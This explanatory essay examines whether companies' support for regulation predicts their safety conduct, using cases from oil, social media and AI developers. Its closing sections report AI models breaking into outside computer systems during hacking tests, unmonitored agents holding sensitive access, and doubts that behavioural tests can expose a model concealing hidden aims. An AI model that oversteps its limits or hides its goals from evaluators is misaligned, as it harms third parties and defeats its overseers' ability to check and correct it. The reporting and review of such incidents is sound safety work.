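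A weak rule may suit the industry better than either the 2024 rule or none. The law firm Bracewell (2026) summarised reporting in February that the EPA would keep the methane rule with changes the industry had asked for, even as it moved to end climate regulation more broadly. Fieldnotes' *'And Not Much More'*, a 2026 investigation by a group that monitors oil and gas companies, concludes that most of them now want to keep some methane rules, but without strict requirements, independent monitoring or fines. It counted at least 38 discussions of methane rules between the industry and the EPA in the administration's first year. It also quotes notes from a private meeting of executives in 2017, according to which companies would begin by acting voluntarily, and "that (and not much more) becomes the regulation".

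Fieldnotes is a critic of the industry, and several of the organisations it contacted objected to how it described their aims, though none disputed its specific facts. If the 2017 notes reflect the supporters' thinking, they fill the gap in Drahos's evidence about how strict a rule the companies wanted. They also suggest a less generous view of being beyond compliance, as a way of setting the level at which regulation would stop. (Taking modest steps to head off stricter rules is known as forestalling.)

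API has openly opposed one part of Biden's policy, a fee on excess methane emissions. Early in 2025, Congress revoked the rule that put the fee into effect, and that May API's president said he hoped for its "permanent repeal" (Santarsiero, 2026, *How the Oil Industry Is Pushing EPA to 'Effectively Gut' Methane Rules*). A group can consistently support methane regulation in general and oppose a charge on methane, but API's 2021 announcement was not support for Biden's whole programme.

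The industry has resisted one of the administration's repeals. When the EPA proposed to end a programme that requires large polluters to report their greenhouse gas emissions, API, AXPC, ExxonMobil, Shell and the US Chamber of Commerce all asked it to keep the programme, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research organisation. Their support was probably genuine, since the government wanted the opposite. They also had a commercial reason, since companies feared that without official figures it would be harder to sell liquefied gas to buyers in Europe and Asia, according to Insurance Journal's *Why Big Oil Is Asking EPA Not to Cut its Polluter Reporting* (2025). Most industry groups also asked the EPA for more flexibility in how they measured methane.

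ExxonMobil still says it supports "practical and effective regulation". Its *Driving reductions in methane emissions* (2026), published in May, reports that the company cut its methane emissions per unit of production by more than 60% between 2016 and 2025. Such cuts are better evidence of its conduct than its support for a rule is, although the company calculated them itself, partly from estimates.

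The EPA says producers of every size, including the largest, told it the 2024 rule was unworkable. The agency has an interest in presenting the industry as united. Companies can correct that impression in their comments on the October proposal, which the agency is accepting until at least mid-December 2026. A company that wants a strict rule can object to ending the leak-reporting programme or to looser standards for small wells, and its letter would show how strict a rule it is willing to defend.

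## Comparing the public position with the company's other lobbying

A company that defends a strict methane rule in a letter to the EPA may also pay lobbyists to weaken it in Congress. An observer therefore has to compare the public position with the rest of the company's lobbying.

In *Climate Protagonists?*, a Stanford Law Review note, Rocchi uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for when companies mislead policymakers about their own policy goals. Her cases come from the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which companies and environmental groups formed in 2007 to press for climate legislation. USCAP had 32 members by the end of 2008, according to Bartosiewicz and Miley. *Naming the Problem* recounts that its leaders issued a detailed blueprint for a cap-and-trade system in January 2009. Rocchi argues that member companies then lobbied against cap-and-trade bills in 2009 and 2010.

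According to Rocchi, a company can use misrepresentation to overstate its support for whatever outcome is politically feasible, or to trade its support for access to the people writing the law. Misrepresentation can also help it shape how a law affects later politics, for example by creating new groups with a reason to defend the law. A company can also lobby through a larger group so that outsiders can't trace the position back to it. She concludes that companies used these methods to weaken and delay climate bills and to find new allies for expanding oil and gas production.

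But some members had good reason to want the law. The bill that the House passed in 2009 was modelled directly on USCAP's draft, and Kennard argues that the support of Alcoa, a founding member, was more than a public relations campaign. USCAP also included BP, Duke Energy and Caterpillar, whose interests were quite different from Alcoa's, so Rocchi and Kennard may each be right about different members. A member could also have wanted the bill to pass while lobbying hard for better terms.

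### Mixed positions and contradictions

Large companies lobby on tax, trade, employment and other issues, often through separate teams, and their positions may not all please the same people. A company can support one safety law and oppose another because it thinks the second is badly written.

One way to tell mixed positions from contradictory ones is to ask whether lawmakers could give the company everything it wants. Suppose a carmaker campaigns for a strict braking standard. If it also lobbies against a steel tariff, its positions are merely mixed, because lawmakers could grant both requests. But if it asks the regulator to exempt every car below a certain weight, and all its own cars are that light, the exemption would defeat the purpose of its public support.

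A contradiction can be unintentional. The bill may have changed between two letters, or one department may not know what another has told a legislator. The company's response when someone points out the conflict can help show whether it was deliberate, because a company that made an honest mistake can withdraw one of the two requests.

A company's positions can also be informative when they don't contradict each other. A company that supports only rules that burden others and opposes every rule that burdens itself may not have lied, but its support is poor evidence that it would keep a costly safety promise.

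### ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

ExxonMobil had promoted a carbon tax for years. In 2021, activists from Greenpeace UK posed as headhunters and recorded an interview with Keith McCoy, a senior company lobbyist in Washington. Channel 4, a British broadcaster, aired it on 30 June. McCoy called a carbon tax "a nonstarter", according to OE Digital's *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy*. Speaking from what he called his "cynical side", he said that the company knew this, "but it gives us a talking point."

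Michigan Public (2021) reported that he also talked about influencing senators to weaken the climate parts of President Biden's infrastructure plan, and said he spoke every week to the office of Joe Manchin, a pivotal Democratic senator. Axios' *Exxon boss tries to make amends for covert lobbyist tapes* (2021) describes another part of the interview, in which he admitted, more plainly than companies usually do, that ExxonMobil had pushed trade groups to the front of a dispute over toxic chemicals because he did not want the company tied to the chemicals.

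ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologised and said the comments "in no way represent the company's position", Energy Voice reported. He reaffirmed the company's "firm commitment" to carbon pricing. McCoy wrote that he was "deeply embarrassed" by what he had said. S&P Global (2021) reported that the company was still calling for a price on carbon that December.

The recording is good evidence that a senior lobbyist thought the tax had no chance of passing but found it useful to support anyway. McCoy believed he was talking to a recruiter, which gave him reason to be frank but also to boast. He did not say that ExxonMobil would fight a carbon tax that had a real chance of passing. HuffPost reported that environmentalists suspected something more serious, that the company backed a tax that could not pass to keep lawmakers from passing more popular climate policies. The recording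 is consistent with that suspicion but does not prove it, because ExxonMobil could also have sincerely preferred a tax, which many economists favour, to separate regulations.

Even so, supporting a policy that can't pass costs a company little. The expected cost is the cost of the policy multiplied by how much the company's endorsement raises the chance that it passes. Suppose a tax would cost a company $2 billion, and looking constructive is worth $20 million to it. If its endorsement raises the tax's chances by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost is only $2 million, so the company would gain by endorsing the tax even if it opposes it. If Congress is about to vote and the endorsement raises the chances by five percentage points, the expected cost is $100 million, and a company that opposes the tax would keep quiet.

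Like the carbon tax, the methane regulation that some companies defended under Trump had poor prospects, but defending it annoyed the administration and the companies' peers. According to McCoy, supporting the carbon tax was useful to ExxonMobil.

Congress could have passed a carbon tax and dropped the climate measures from Biden's plan, and ExxonMobil could argue that the tax made those measures unnecessary. But if McCoy was right that the tax would not pass, Congress was likely to grant only the request that weakened climate policy. An observer should therefore ask what would happen if lawmakers granted only the requests with a realistic chance.

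### Support with conditions attached

Companies often announce that they support a rule and then ask for changes to it. In *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026) used a language model to sort companies' own descriptions of their climate lobbying. They told it not to treat the word "support" as proof that a company wanted stronger policy. They listed warning signs such as later deadlines, exemptions, weaker monitoring or penalties, and voluntary measures in place of binding ones.

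They also listed federal preemption of stronger state laws, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Suppose a state requires companies to test a product for three dangers, and a federal bill would override that law and require a test for only one of them. A company that backs the bill can say it supports mandatory testing, even though the bill would remove two of the three required tests.

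A company can have honest reasons to want a single national rule, since complying with many different state laws is expensive. An observer can learn how much preempting state laws matters to the company by checking whether it would support the same federal rule as a minimum that states could exceed. If it would not, preemption was a large part of what it wanted.

A company can strike a similar bargain by accepting some regulation in exchange for partial immunity from lawsuits. Philip Morris's legal staff considered something like this in 1998. Here too, an observer should compare the whole package with current law.

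A weak law can also keep a stronger one from passing, even if it doesn't legally override it, because lawmakers who have just passed a bill on a subject may not return to it for years. A company's support for a weaker bill makes it hard to prove that the company wants to block the stronger one, since it may think only the weaker one can pass. It helps to know what the company did when the stronger bill had enough votes.

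Some requested changes correct real mistakes in a bill, so asking for a change does not by itself discredit the company. An observer should check whether the rule would still serve its main purpose after the change, and whether the company keeps supporting the bill if lawmakers reject the change.

### Facebook and the sex-trafficking bill

In 2017 the US Senate considered the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA), which would make internet companies responsible for sex-trafficking advertisements on their sites. It would narrow Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

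The Internet Association, whose more than 40 members included Facebook, Google and Amazon, opposed the bill. In its *Statement On The Introduction Of The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act*, the association's president condemned trafficking but called the bill "overly broad" and predicted frivolous lawsuits against legitimate companies. Its general counsel argued against the bill at a Senate hearing on 19 September, according to Next TV's *Computer Cos. to Hill*.

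Senators then clarified that a company would have to "knowingly" assist, support or facilitate trafficking. The Internet Association endorsed the revised bill on 3 November, and its *Statement In Support Of The Bipartisan Compromise* cited "important changes" to the bill (JD Supra, 2017). The following Tuesday, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, thanked the bill's sponsors and promised to support it in Congress. Google told The Verge (2017) that it had nothing to add to the association's statement.

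A year later, *Delay, Deny and Deflect* (Frenkel, Confessore and colleagues, 2018), a New York Times investigation, reported that Facebook had split from other technology companies over the bill. Two congressional staffers and three industry officials told the reporters that Facebook had hoped to repair its relations with both parties, which were angry about Russian interference on its platform and its treatment of conservatives. Facebook replied in its *New York Times Update* (2018) that Sandberg had championed the bill because she thought it was right, and that the company had faced "considerable criticism" for it.

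Facebook publicly backed the bill four days after its own association did, which makes it harder to call the company a dissenter, though it may have led in private. Techdirt's *Facebook's Policy Team Steamrolled On FOSTA By Sheryl Sandberg's Personal Priorities* (2018) argues that the bill was making no progress until Facebook changed its position. Other groups never came to support it. Politico's *Senate Passes Sex Trafficking Bill in Defeat for Weakened Tech Industry* reports that NetChoice, another technology association, was still trying to stop or weaken the legislation as it gained momentum in 2018.

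Techdirt, a severe critic of the law, also supplies some of the best evidence that Sandberg was sincere. Facebook's policy experts had worked hard to stop the bill, and a company that wanted only to please Congress would probably have relied on their advice about how to do it. Facebook also took on legal risk by supporting the law, and someone had already sued the company under it by November 2018.

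The i2Coalition, an association of internet infrastructure companies, pointed out in its *Statement On Passage* of the final bill that small and medium-sized businesses relied on Section 230. Facebook could afford lawyers and moderators that these businesses could not, so the law was less of a burden for Facebook, even if it had no wish to harm them.

Facebook was also lobbying on a bill that concerned its own advertising business. In October 2017 Senators Mark Warner and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Honest Ads Act, which would make internet companies disclose who bought political advertisements. Within days Facebook hired Warner's former chief of staff to lobby on it. A spokesman for Klobuchar told Frenkel and colleagues that Facebook had pushed to leave out "issue ads", which address political topics, and that she had refused.

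Facebook endorsed SESTA, which would burden the whole internet, but tried to narrow the bill aimed at its own most embarrassing problem. The two positions were compatible, since lawmakers could have passed SESTA and also exempted issue ads from the other bill. Facebook's support for SESTA may have reflected Sandberg's convictions about trafficking, but it was weak evidence of how the company would respond to other rules.

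### Facebook asks for new internet rules

By 2021, Facebook was advertising on podcasts and television that it supported "updated internet regulations". Its fact sheet, *The Internet Needs New Rules*, said Congress had not passed comprehensive internet regulation since 1996.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made a more specific proposal to Congress that March. As Axios' *Zuckerberg suggests how to tweak tech's liability shield* (2021) explains, platforms would keep their Section 230 protection for certain kinds of unlawful content only if they followed best practices for dealing with it. They would have to show that they had adequate systems for finding and removing it, but would not be liable for individual posts those systems missed.

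Facebook already had large moderation systems. Its parent company, Meta, later advertised that it had 40,000 people working on safety and security. A new competitor would have to build such systems or risk losing its legal protection. The campaign group Fight for the Future warned that limiting Section 230 "could devastate" smaller platforms, according to ETCentric's *Congress Grills Big Tech Executives on Accountability Issues*. Zuckerberg had partly anticipated this objection. He suggested that the body setting the best practices could create different standards for smaller platforms, according to EFF, a digital rights group that criticised the plan as vague. He did not give the details needed to judge whether this would have protected them.

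Facebook's critics doubted that it was trying to get any law passed. It spent nearly $20 million on federal lobbying in 2020, more than all but five other organisations, according to The Markup's *What does Facebook mean when it says it supports internet regulations* (2021). Warner told The Markup that Facebook knew exactly how to get a bill signed into law but had made only limited efforts to do so, while it "continued to sponsor a number of groups focused on undermining regulatory proposals". Warner was not neutral, because he had written several of the bills, but that also put him in a good position to know who was helping.

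Facebook funded the American Edge Project, a group that campaigned against stronger antitrust enforcement. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* accuses Facebook of using the group to fight regulation quietly while presenting itself as cooperative in its own advertisements. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reports that American Edge later ran advertisements against AI regulation too.

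Funding American Edge did not directly contradict Facebook's proposal. Congress could have rewritten Section 230 and left antitrust law alone, and Facebook could say it had never asked for new antitrust laws. But the slogan "updated internet regulations" was so broad that it committed the company to very little. Most people who heard that Facebook supported them would not have guessed that it was paying a group to oppose some of the most important proposed regulations.

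A company's work to get a law passed is often better evidence of its position than its slogan. An observer can ask whether it has published draft text, testified for a particular bill or sent lobbyists to find votes. Facebook's advertisements show that it was willing to spend money to be seen as a supporter of regulation, but not that it was willing to spend money to get regulation passed.

### What lobbying records reveal

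American companies must report every quarter which subjects they lobbied the federal government on and how much they spent, but not whether they supported or opposed a bill. The May 2026 version of the study by Leippold and colleagues uses 288,596 of these reports, filed for US-listed companies between 2001 and 2025. About 10% concerned climate policy.

The researchers first estimated how much of the spending in each report went to climate lobbying. They divided the money equally among the issues the report listed. If a company spent $120,000 on three issues and one mentioned a climate bill, they counted $40,000.

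They then inferred the direction of each company's climate lobbying from political donations. They classed the lobbying as against climate policy if the company's executives had given at least 75% of their donations over three years to Republicans, and as in favour if at least 75% had gone to Democrats. When the executives' donations were inconclusive, the researchers used those of the lobbyists named in the report.

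By this measure, companies that lobbied on climate in a given year spent an average of $267,000 against climate policy and $195,000 for it. A few large spenders account for much of this, since the median was $25,000 against and zero in favour. Companies' associations leaned much further. The 71 associations in the study spent about $662 million against climate policy and $150 million for it, a ratio of more than four to one. (The researchers chose associations that were prominent in climate disputes, so the ratio may not hold for others.)

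The classifications agree reasonably well with outside ratings of companies' climate positions, but they can't identify a company that lobbies both for and against climate policy. When the method relies on executives' donations, it gives all of a company's climate lobbying that year the same label. General Motors executives have given 78% of their donations to Democrats since 2010. If the balance was similar during Trump's first term, the method would have counted GM's lobbying on fuel economy as favourable to climate policy while GM was supporting Trump's weaker standards. ExxonMobil executives gave 97% of their donations to Republicans, so any lobbying by the company for a carbon tax would count as opposition to climate policy.

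The reports themselves seldom show which side a company is on. When the researchers had a language model read the descriptions of climate lobbying, it found no clear position in 76% of the reports. It classed 20% as favouring climate policy and only 4% as opposing it, although the donation-based estimates show more money on the opposing side. The researchers think companies are probably less willing to put opposition in writing than support.

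An August 2024 version of the study by Leippold and colleagues described a recent trend of companies "camouflaging" their climate lobbying. It said that some increasingly listed bill titles or numbers instead of naming the climate issue. Keywords alone could identify 58% of FedEx's spending against climate policy in 2009, but only 4% in 2022. The 2026 version no longer makes this claim. Its figures also suggest that supporters of climate policy use vague descriptions too, because a keyword search would miss about 41% of the spending for climate policy and 28% of the spending against it. Anyone can also look up a bill number to see exactly which bill a company lobbied on.

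Because these records are vague, an observer who finds no opposing lobbying in them has learned little. Suppose that 40 of 100 companies that publicly support a rule are quietly working against it, and that a search of the records exposes 10 of them. Of the remaining 90 companies, 30 are still working against the rule, so the observer's estimate of the chance that any one of them is doing so should fall only from 40% to 33%.

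## Testing whether a policy position predicts safety practice

A company can pass every check so far and still be unsafe. Its lobbying shows what it wants from lawmakers, but its managers and engineers decide what happens inside its plants or laboratories. To infer good practice from a policy position, an observer has to accept four premises:

1. The company sincerely wants the rule it supports.
2. Its view of the law reflects the priorities it applies to its own business.
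3. Those priorities last when competition makes them expensive.
4. The company is competent enough to do what it intends.

All four can be likely and the conclusion still doubtful. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that those before it are true, the chance that all of them are is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. (A company may also behave safely for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, so this is the chance that the argument holds, not the chance that the company is safe.)

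### Why a sincere supporter may not act alone

Suppose a company values the extra safety from a safeguard at $100 million. The safeguard would cost the company $50 million if its competitors had to adopt it too, but $200 million if the company acted alone, because customers would leave for cheaper or faster products. The company would gain $50 million from a law requiring the safeguard and lose $100 million by adopting it voluntarily, so it would campaign sincerely for the law but not adopt the safeguard until the law passed.

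A company can want a rule because it doesn't trust itself or its competitors to behave well without one. In that case, its support is evidence of how it would act under the law, but poor evidence of how it acts now.

### BP from 1997 to 2025

In May 1997 John Browne, chief executive of the oil company BP, said in a speech at Stanford University that companies should act on climate change before scientists had settled every question. Around the same time, BP left the Global Climate Coalition, a group of companies and trade associations that lobbied against limits on greenhouse gases. BP was the first major oil company to break with the industry's position.

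Browne followed this in 1998 with a pledge to cut emissions from BP's own operations to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. BP kept the pledge, and Browne announced in 2002 that it had already reached the target. He said the savings from using less energy had more than covered the expense. The target left out the much larger emissions from customers burning BP's fuel.

Meanwhile, BP's industrial safety record was very poor. In March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed cost-cutting and pressure to keep up production, among other failings. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of ordinary workplace injuries for a sign that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. In 2006 a corroded BP pipeline in Alaska leaked about 200,000 gallons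 of oil. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. A federal judge later found BP grossly negligent.

None of this shows that Browne was insincere about the climate. Cutting emissions and preventing explosions are different jobs, and a company can care about one while neglecting the other.

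In 2020, under a new chief executive, Bernard Looney, BP made a far more expensive promise, to produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019. It also left three American trade associations over climate policy. In February 2023, after energy prices soared, BP reduced the planned cut to 25%. Two years later Looney's successor, Murray Auchincloss, abandoned the cut, said that BP had gone too far, too fast, and announced that production would rise. He also reduced planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year. BP's shares had lagged behind its rivals', and the activist investor Elliott had bought a large stake.

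A defender could reasonably argue that BP's beliefs had not changed, and that without a law limiting the whole industry, its sacrifice would have done little for the climate because customers could buy their oil elsewhere. But that was just as true in 2020, when BP made the promise.

An observer who trusted BP because of its 1997 break with the industry would have been right about its emissions target, which saved the company money, but badly wrong about safety at its refineries and wells. The observer could have been misled again in 2020 about a target that required BP to give up profitable business.

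### What studies of other companies found

Researchers who compare companies' lobbying with their environmental performance have mostly measured how much companies lobby, since American disclosure reports seldom show which side a company is on. Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016), in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, compared American companies' spending on climate lobbying with their greenhouse gas emissions and found a U-shaped relationship, in which the cleanest and the dirtiest companies spent the most. The clean ones may have wanted stricter rules, as the raising-rivals'-costs theory predicts. But the finding doesn't show whether a company that supports a rule pollutes less than a similar company that opposes it.

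There is more evidence on whether companies live up to what they say about themselves. *Nothing but the Truth?* (de Bettignies, Liu and Robinson, 2020) cites several studies that found gaps. One found that the emissions American electric utilities reported to a voluntary government register differed from emissions calculated from the fuel they used. Another found that companies in four sectors did not always carry out the environmental policies they committed to. A third found that signing the United Nations' principles for responsible investment attracted money to investment managers' funds, but the funds did not score higher on environmental and social measures. These studies concern promises rather than lobbying, so they are evidence about the later premises, not about whether a policy position is sincere.

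De Bettignies and colleagues also model when such claims become more honest. A company announces that it is socially responsible, a claim nobody can check. It may then obtain evidence about its performance, such as a measurement of its emissions, which it can publish or claim not to have. A responsible company publishes the evidence, while an irresponsible one withholds it and hopes to pass for a responsible company that had nothing to report.

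Suppose that 30 of 100 companies are responsible and all 100 claim to be. If companies obtain evidence only 20% of the time, 24 responsible companies and all 70 irresponsible ones show none, so a company that shows no evidence has about a 26% chance of being responsible. If they obtain evidence 90% of the time, only 3 responsible companies show none, along with the same 70 irresponsible ones, and the chance falls to about 4%. Irresponsible companies then have less reason to make the claim, because customers in the model think worse of a liar than of a company that admits it only wants profits.

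The researchers tested this on a 2013 British law that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions unless obtaining the figures was impractical. They compared British companies with similar ones in 15 other European countries. After the law, British companies increased their reporting of environmental engagement more slowly than the others did, especially if they had not often disclosed their emissions before. Companies seem to boast less about their environmental engagement when they can no longer plausibly say that they have nothing to measure.

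### AI companies' promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

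The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which signed last, scored lowest, at 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where they averaged about 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether companies that favour regulation scored higher. Companies' positions on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, allow a very rough comparison. Anthropic, which had concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, met 24 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which opposed the bill, met 25, 23 and 20. Four companies are far too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign in these scores that support for regulation predicted better compliance.

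Other differences between companies mattered more. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Most forum members and early signatories were the large developers whose businesses best suited the commitments.

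The scores also measure what companies published, which can differ from what they did. A company that had excellent security but kept the details secret would get no points for it. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produced either. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

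### How three developers revised their safety frameworks

The most detailed safety commitments in the AI industry are the developers' own frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will apply. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company has since kept a public log of changes to the policy. In 2024 it admitted several small lapses, including tests completed three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed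 the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision, but the company began applying its safeguards for those models the same month, so the change came just as the standard was about to take effect.

The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will adopt whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a list of safety goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the changes. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak support for collective action. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, since outside experts considered the highest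 level of security against theft unattainable at the time. Anthropic said it could have met the old policy by choosing easy definitions for the higher levels, which were still undefined, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic more bluntly cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, whereas the earlier policy had required it to pause under specified conditions.

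OpenAI had already made its framework conditional in April 2025, when it wrote that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. But that September it expanded its framework to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale or resist being shut down.

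These three companies took different positions on AI legislation, but each kept the option to respond to less careful competitors. The sincere company in the example with the $200 million safeguard would do the same, and so would an insincere one. Anthropic's rewrite is therefore weak evidence that it was insincere, but much stronger evidence that its priorities alone will not always make it keep an expensive promise.

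Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would dispute the emphasis. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had listed nine of the company's actions that he thought were at odds with its stated concern for safety. Amodei replied in October 2026 by listing costly choices the company had made over the past year, including strict filters against biological misuse, a delayed model release and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic and OpenAI also both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after their models misbehaved in 2026 (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*), and neither waited for a law to require it.

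But Amodei had also called that September for the whole industry to slow down, and in November METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators in regardless of what its competitors did, but its share prospectus made clear that it would not slow down alone, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Refusing to slow down alone is consistent with wanting a rule for everyone. Still, the call to slow down did not predict Anthropic's own pace.

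### Whether the safeguards worked

A company can fail to keep a promise even when it intends to keep it. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what its models answer, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. In February 2026, during that gap, Anthropic cited the classifiers as a success of its safety policy.

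Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' computer systems four times during tests of their hacking skills. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

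Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. In August 2026, while gathering records for an outside review by METR, it found a fourth in a set of tests with internet access that its original search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

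These failures are stronger evidence about Anthropic's competence than about its motives. They are also known largely because Anthropic reported them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company for disclosing alarming facts in August 2026 that it did not have to reveal, including that unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. Penalising Anthropic for these admissions while assuming that quieter companies have clean records would reward companies for not disclosing their failures.

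### What METR could and could not confirm

In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of that claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

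This supports Anthropic's conclusion but is little evidence that its safety practices are good. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, the reassurance weakens as the models improve, whatever policies the company lobbies for.

METR reached similar verdicts on another part of Anthropic's reports, which covers AI that speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support that conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

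For the October review, the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access to the company's private data for its November work. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them, but readers have to trust its judgement on the points that matter most.

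Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside. The criticism is serious, but it doesn't explain METR's unfavourable findings, which a reviewer beholden to Anthropic would have had reason to soften.

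Even with better access, auditors could not verify every safety claim. Cotra observes that AI companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can't prove a model has no hidden aims, because a model that conceals them during testing produces the same results as one that has none. An auditor can more easily check whether a filter was running or a test took place on time.

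A company's willingness to let reviewers in does not seem to follow its policy positions closely either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside four developers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta took part, though Meta has funded a group that advertises against AI regulation.

### Making the promise enforceable

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. A law that binds the company and its competitors has the advantage of removing a sincere company's reason for not acting alone. In the earlier example, it reduces the cost of the safeguard from $200 million to $50 million.

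Such a law also needs inspectors. Federal rules on preventing major chemical accidents had applied to Texas City for more than a decade before the explosion. Regulators fined BP $21 million afterwards, and in 2009 they proposed another $87 million in fines because BP had not fixed hazards it had agreed to fix.

California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, took effect in January 2026 and gives some legal force to what developers say about themselves. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about their compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

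For the smallest company in that group, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the fine alone would rarely make an expensive promise worth keeping. The company might lose more, in customers and government contracts, from an official finding that it had lied about safety. SB 53 also lets each developer write its own framework, and it omits the outside safety determinations that SB 1047 would have required, as Seth and Sankarapu note.

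Anthropic addresses such laws in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin complained that the framework was weaker than the voluntary policy and contained nothing binding about models that the company uses only internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. An observer can compare the two documents to find promises that appear only in the voluntary one, for which the company has not accepted the same legal risk.

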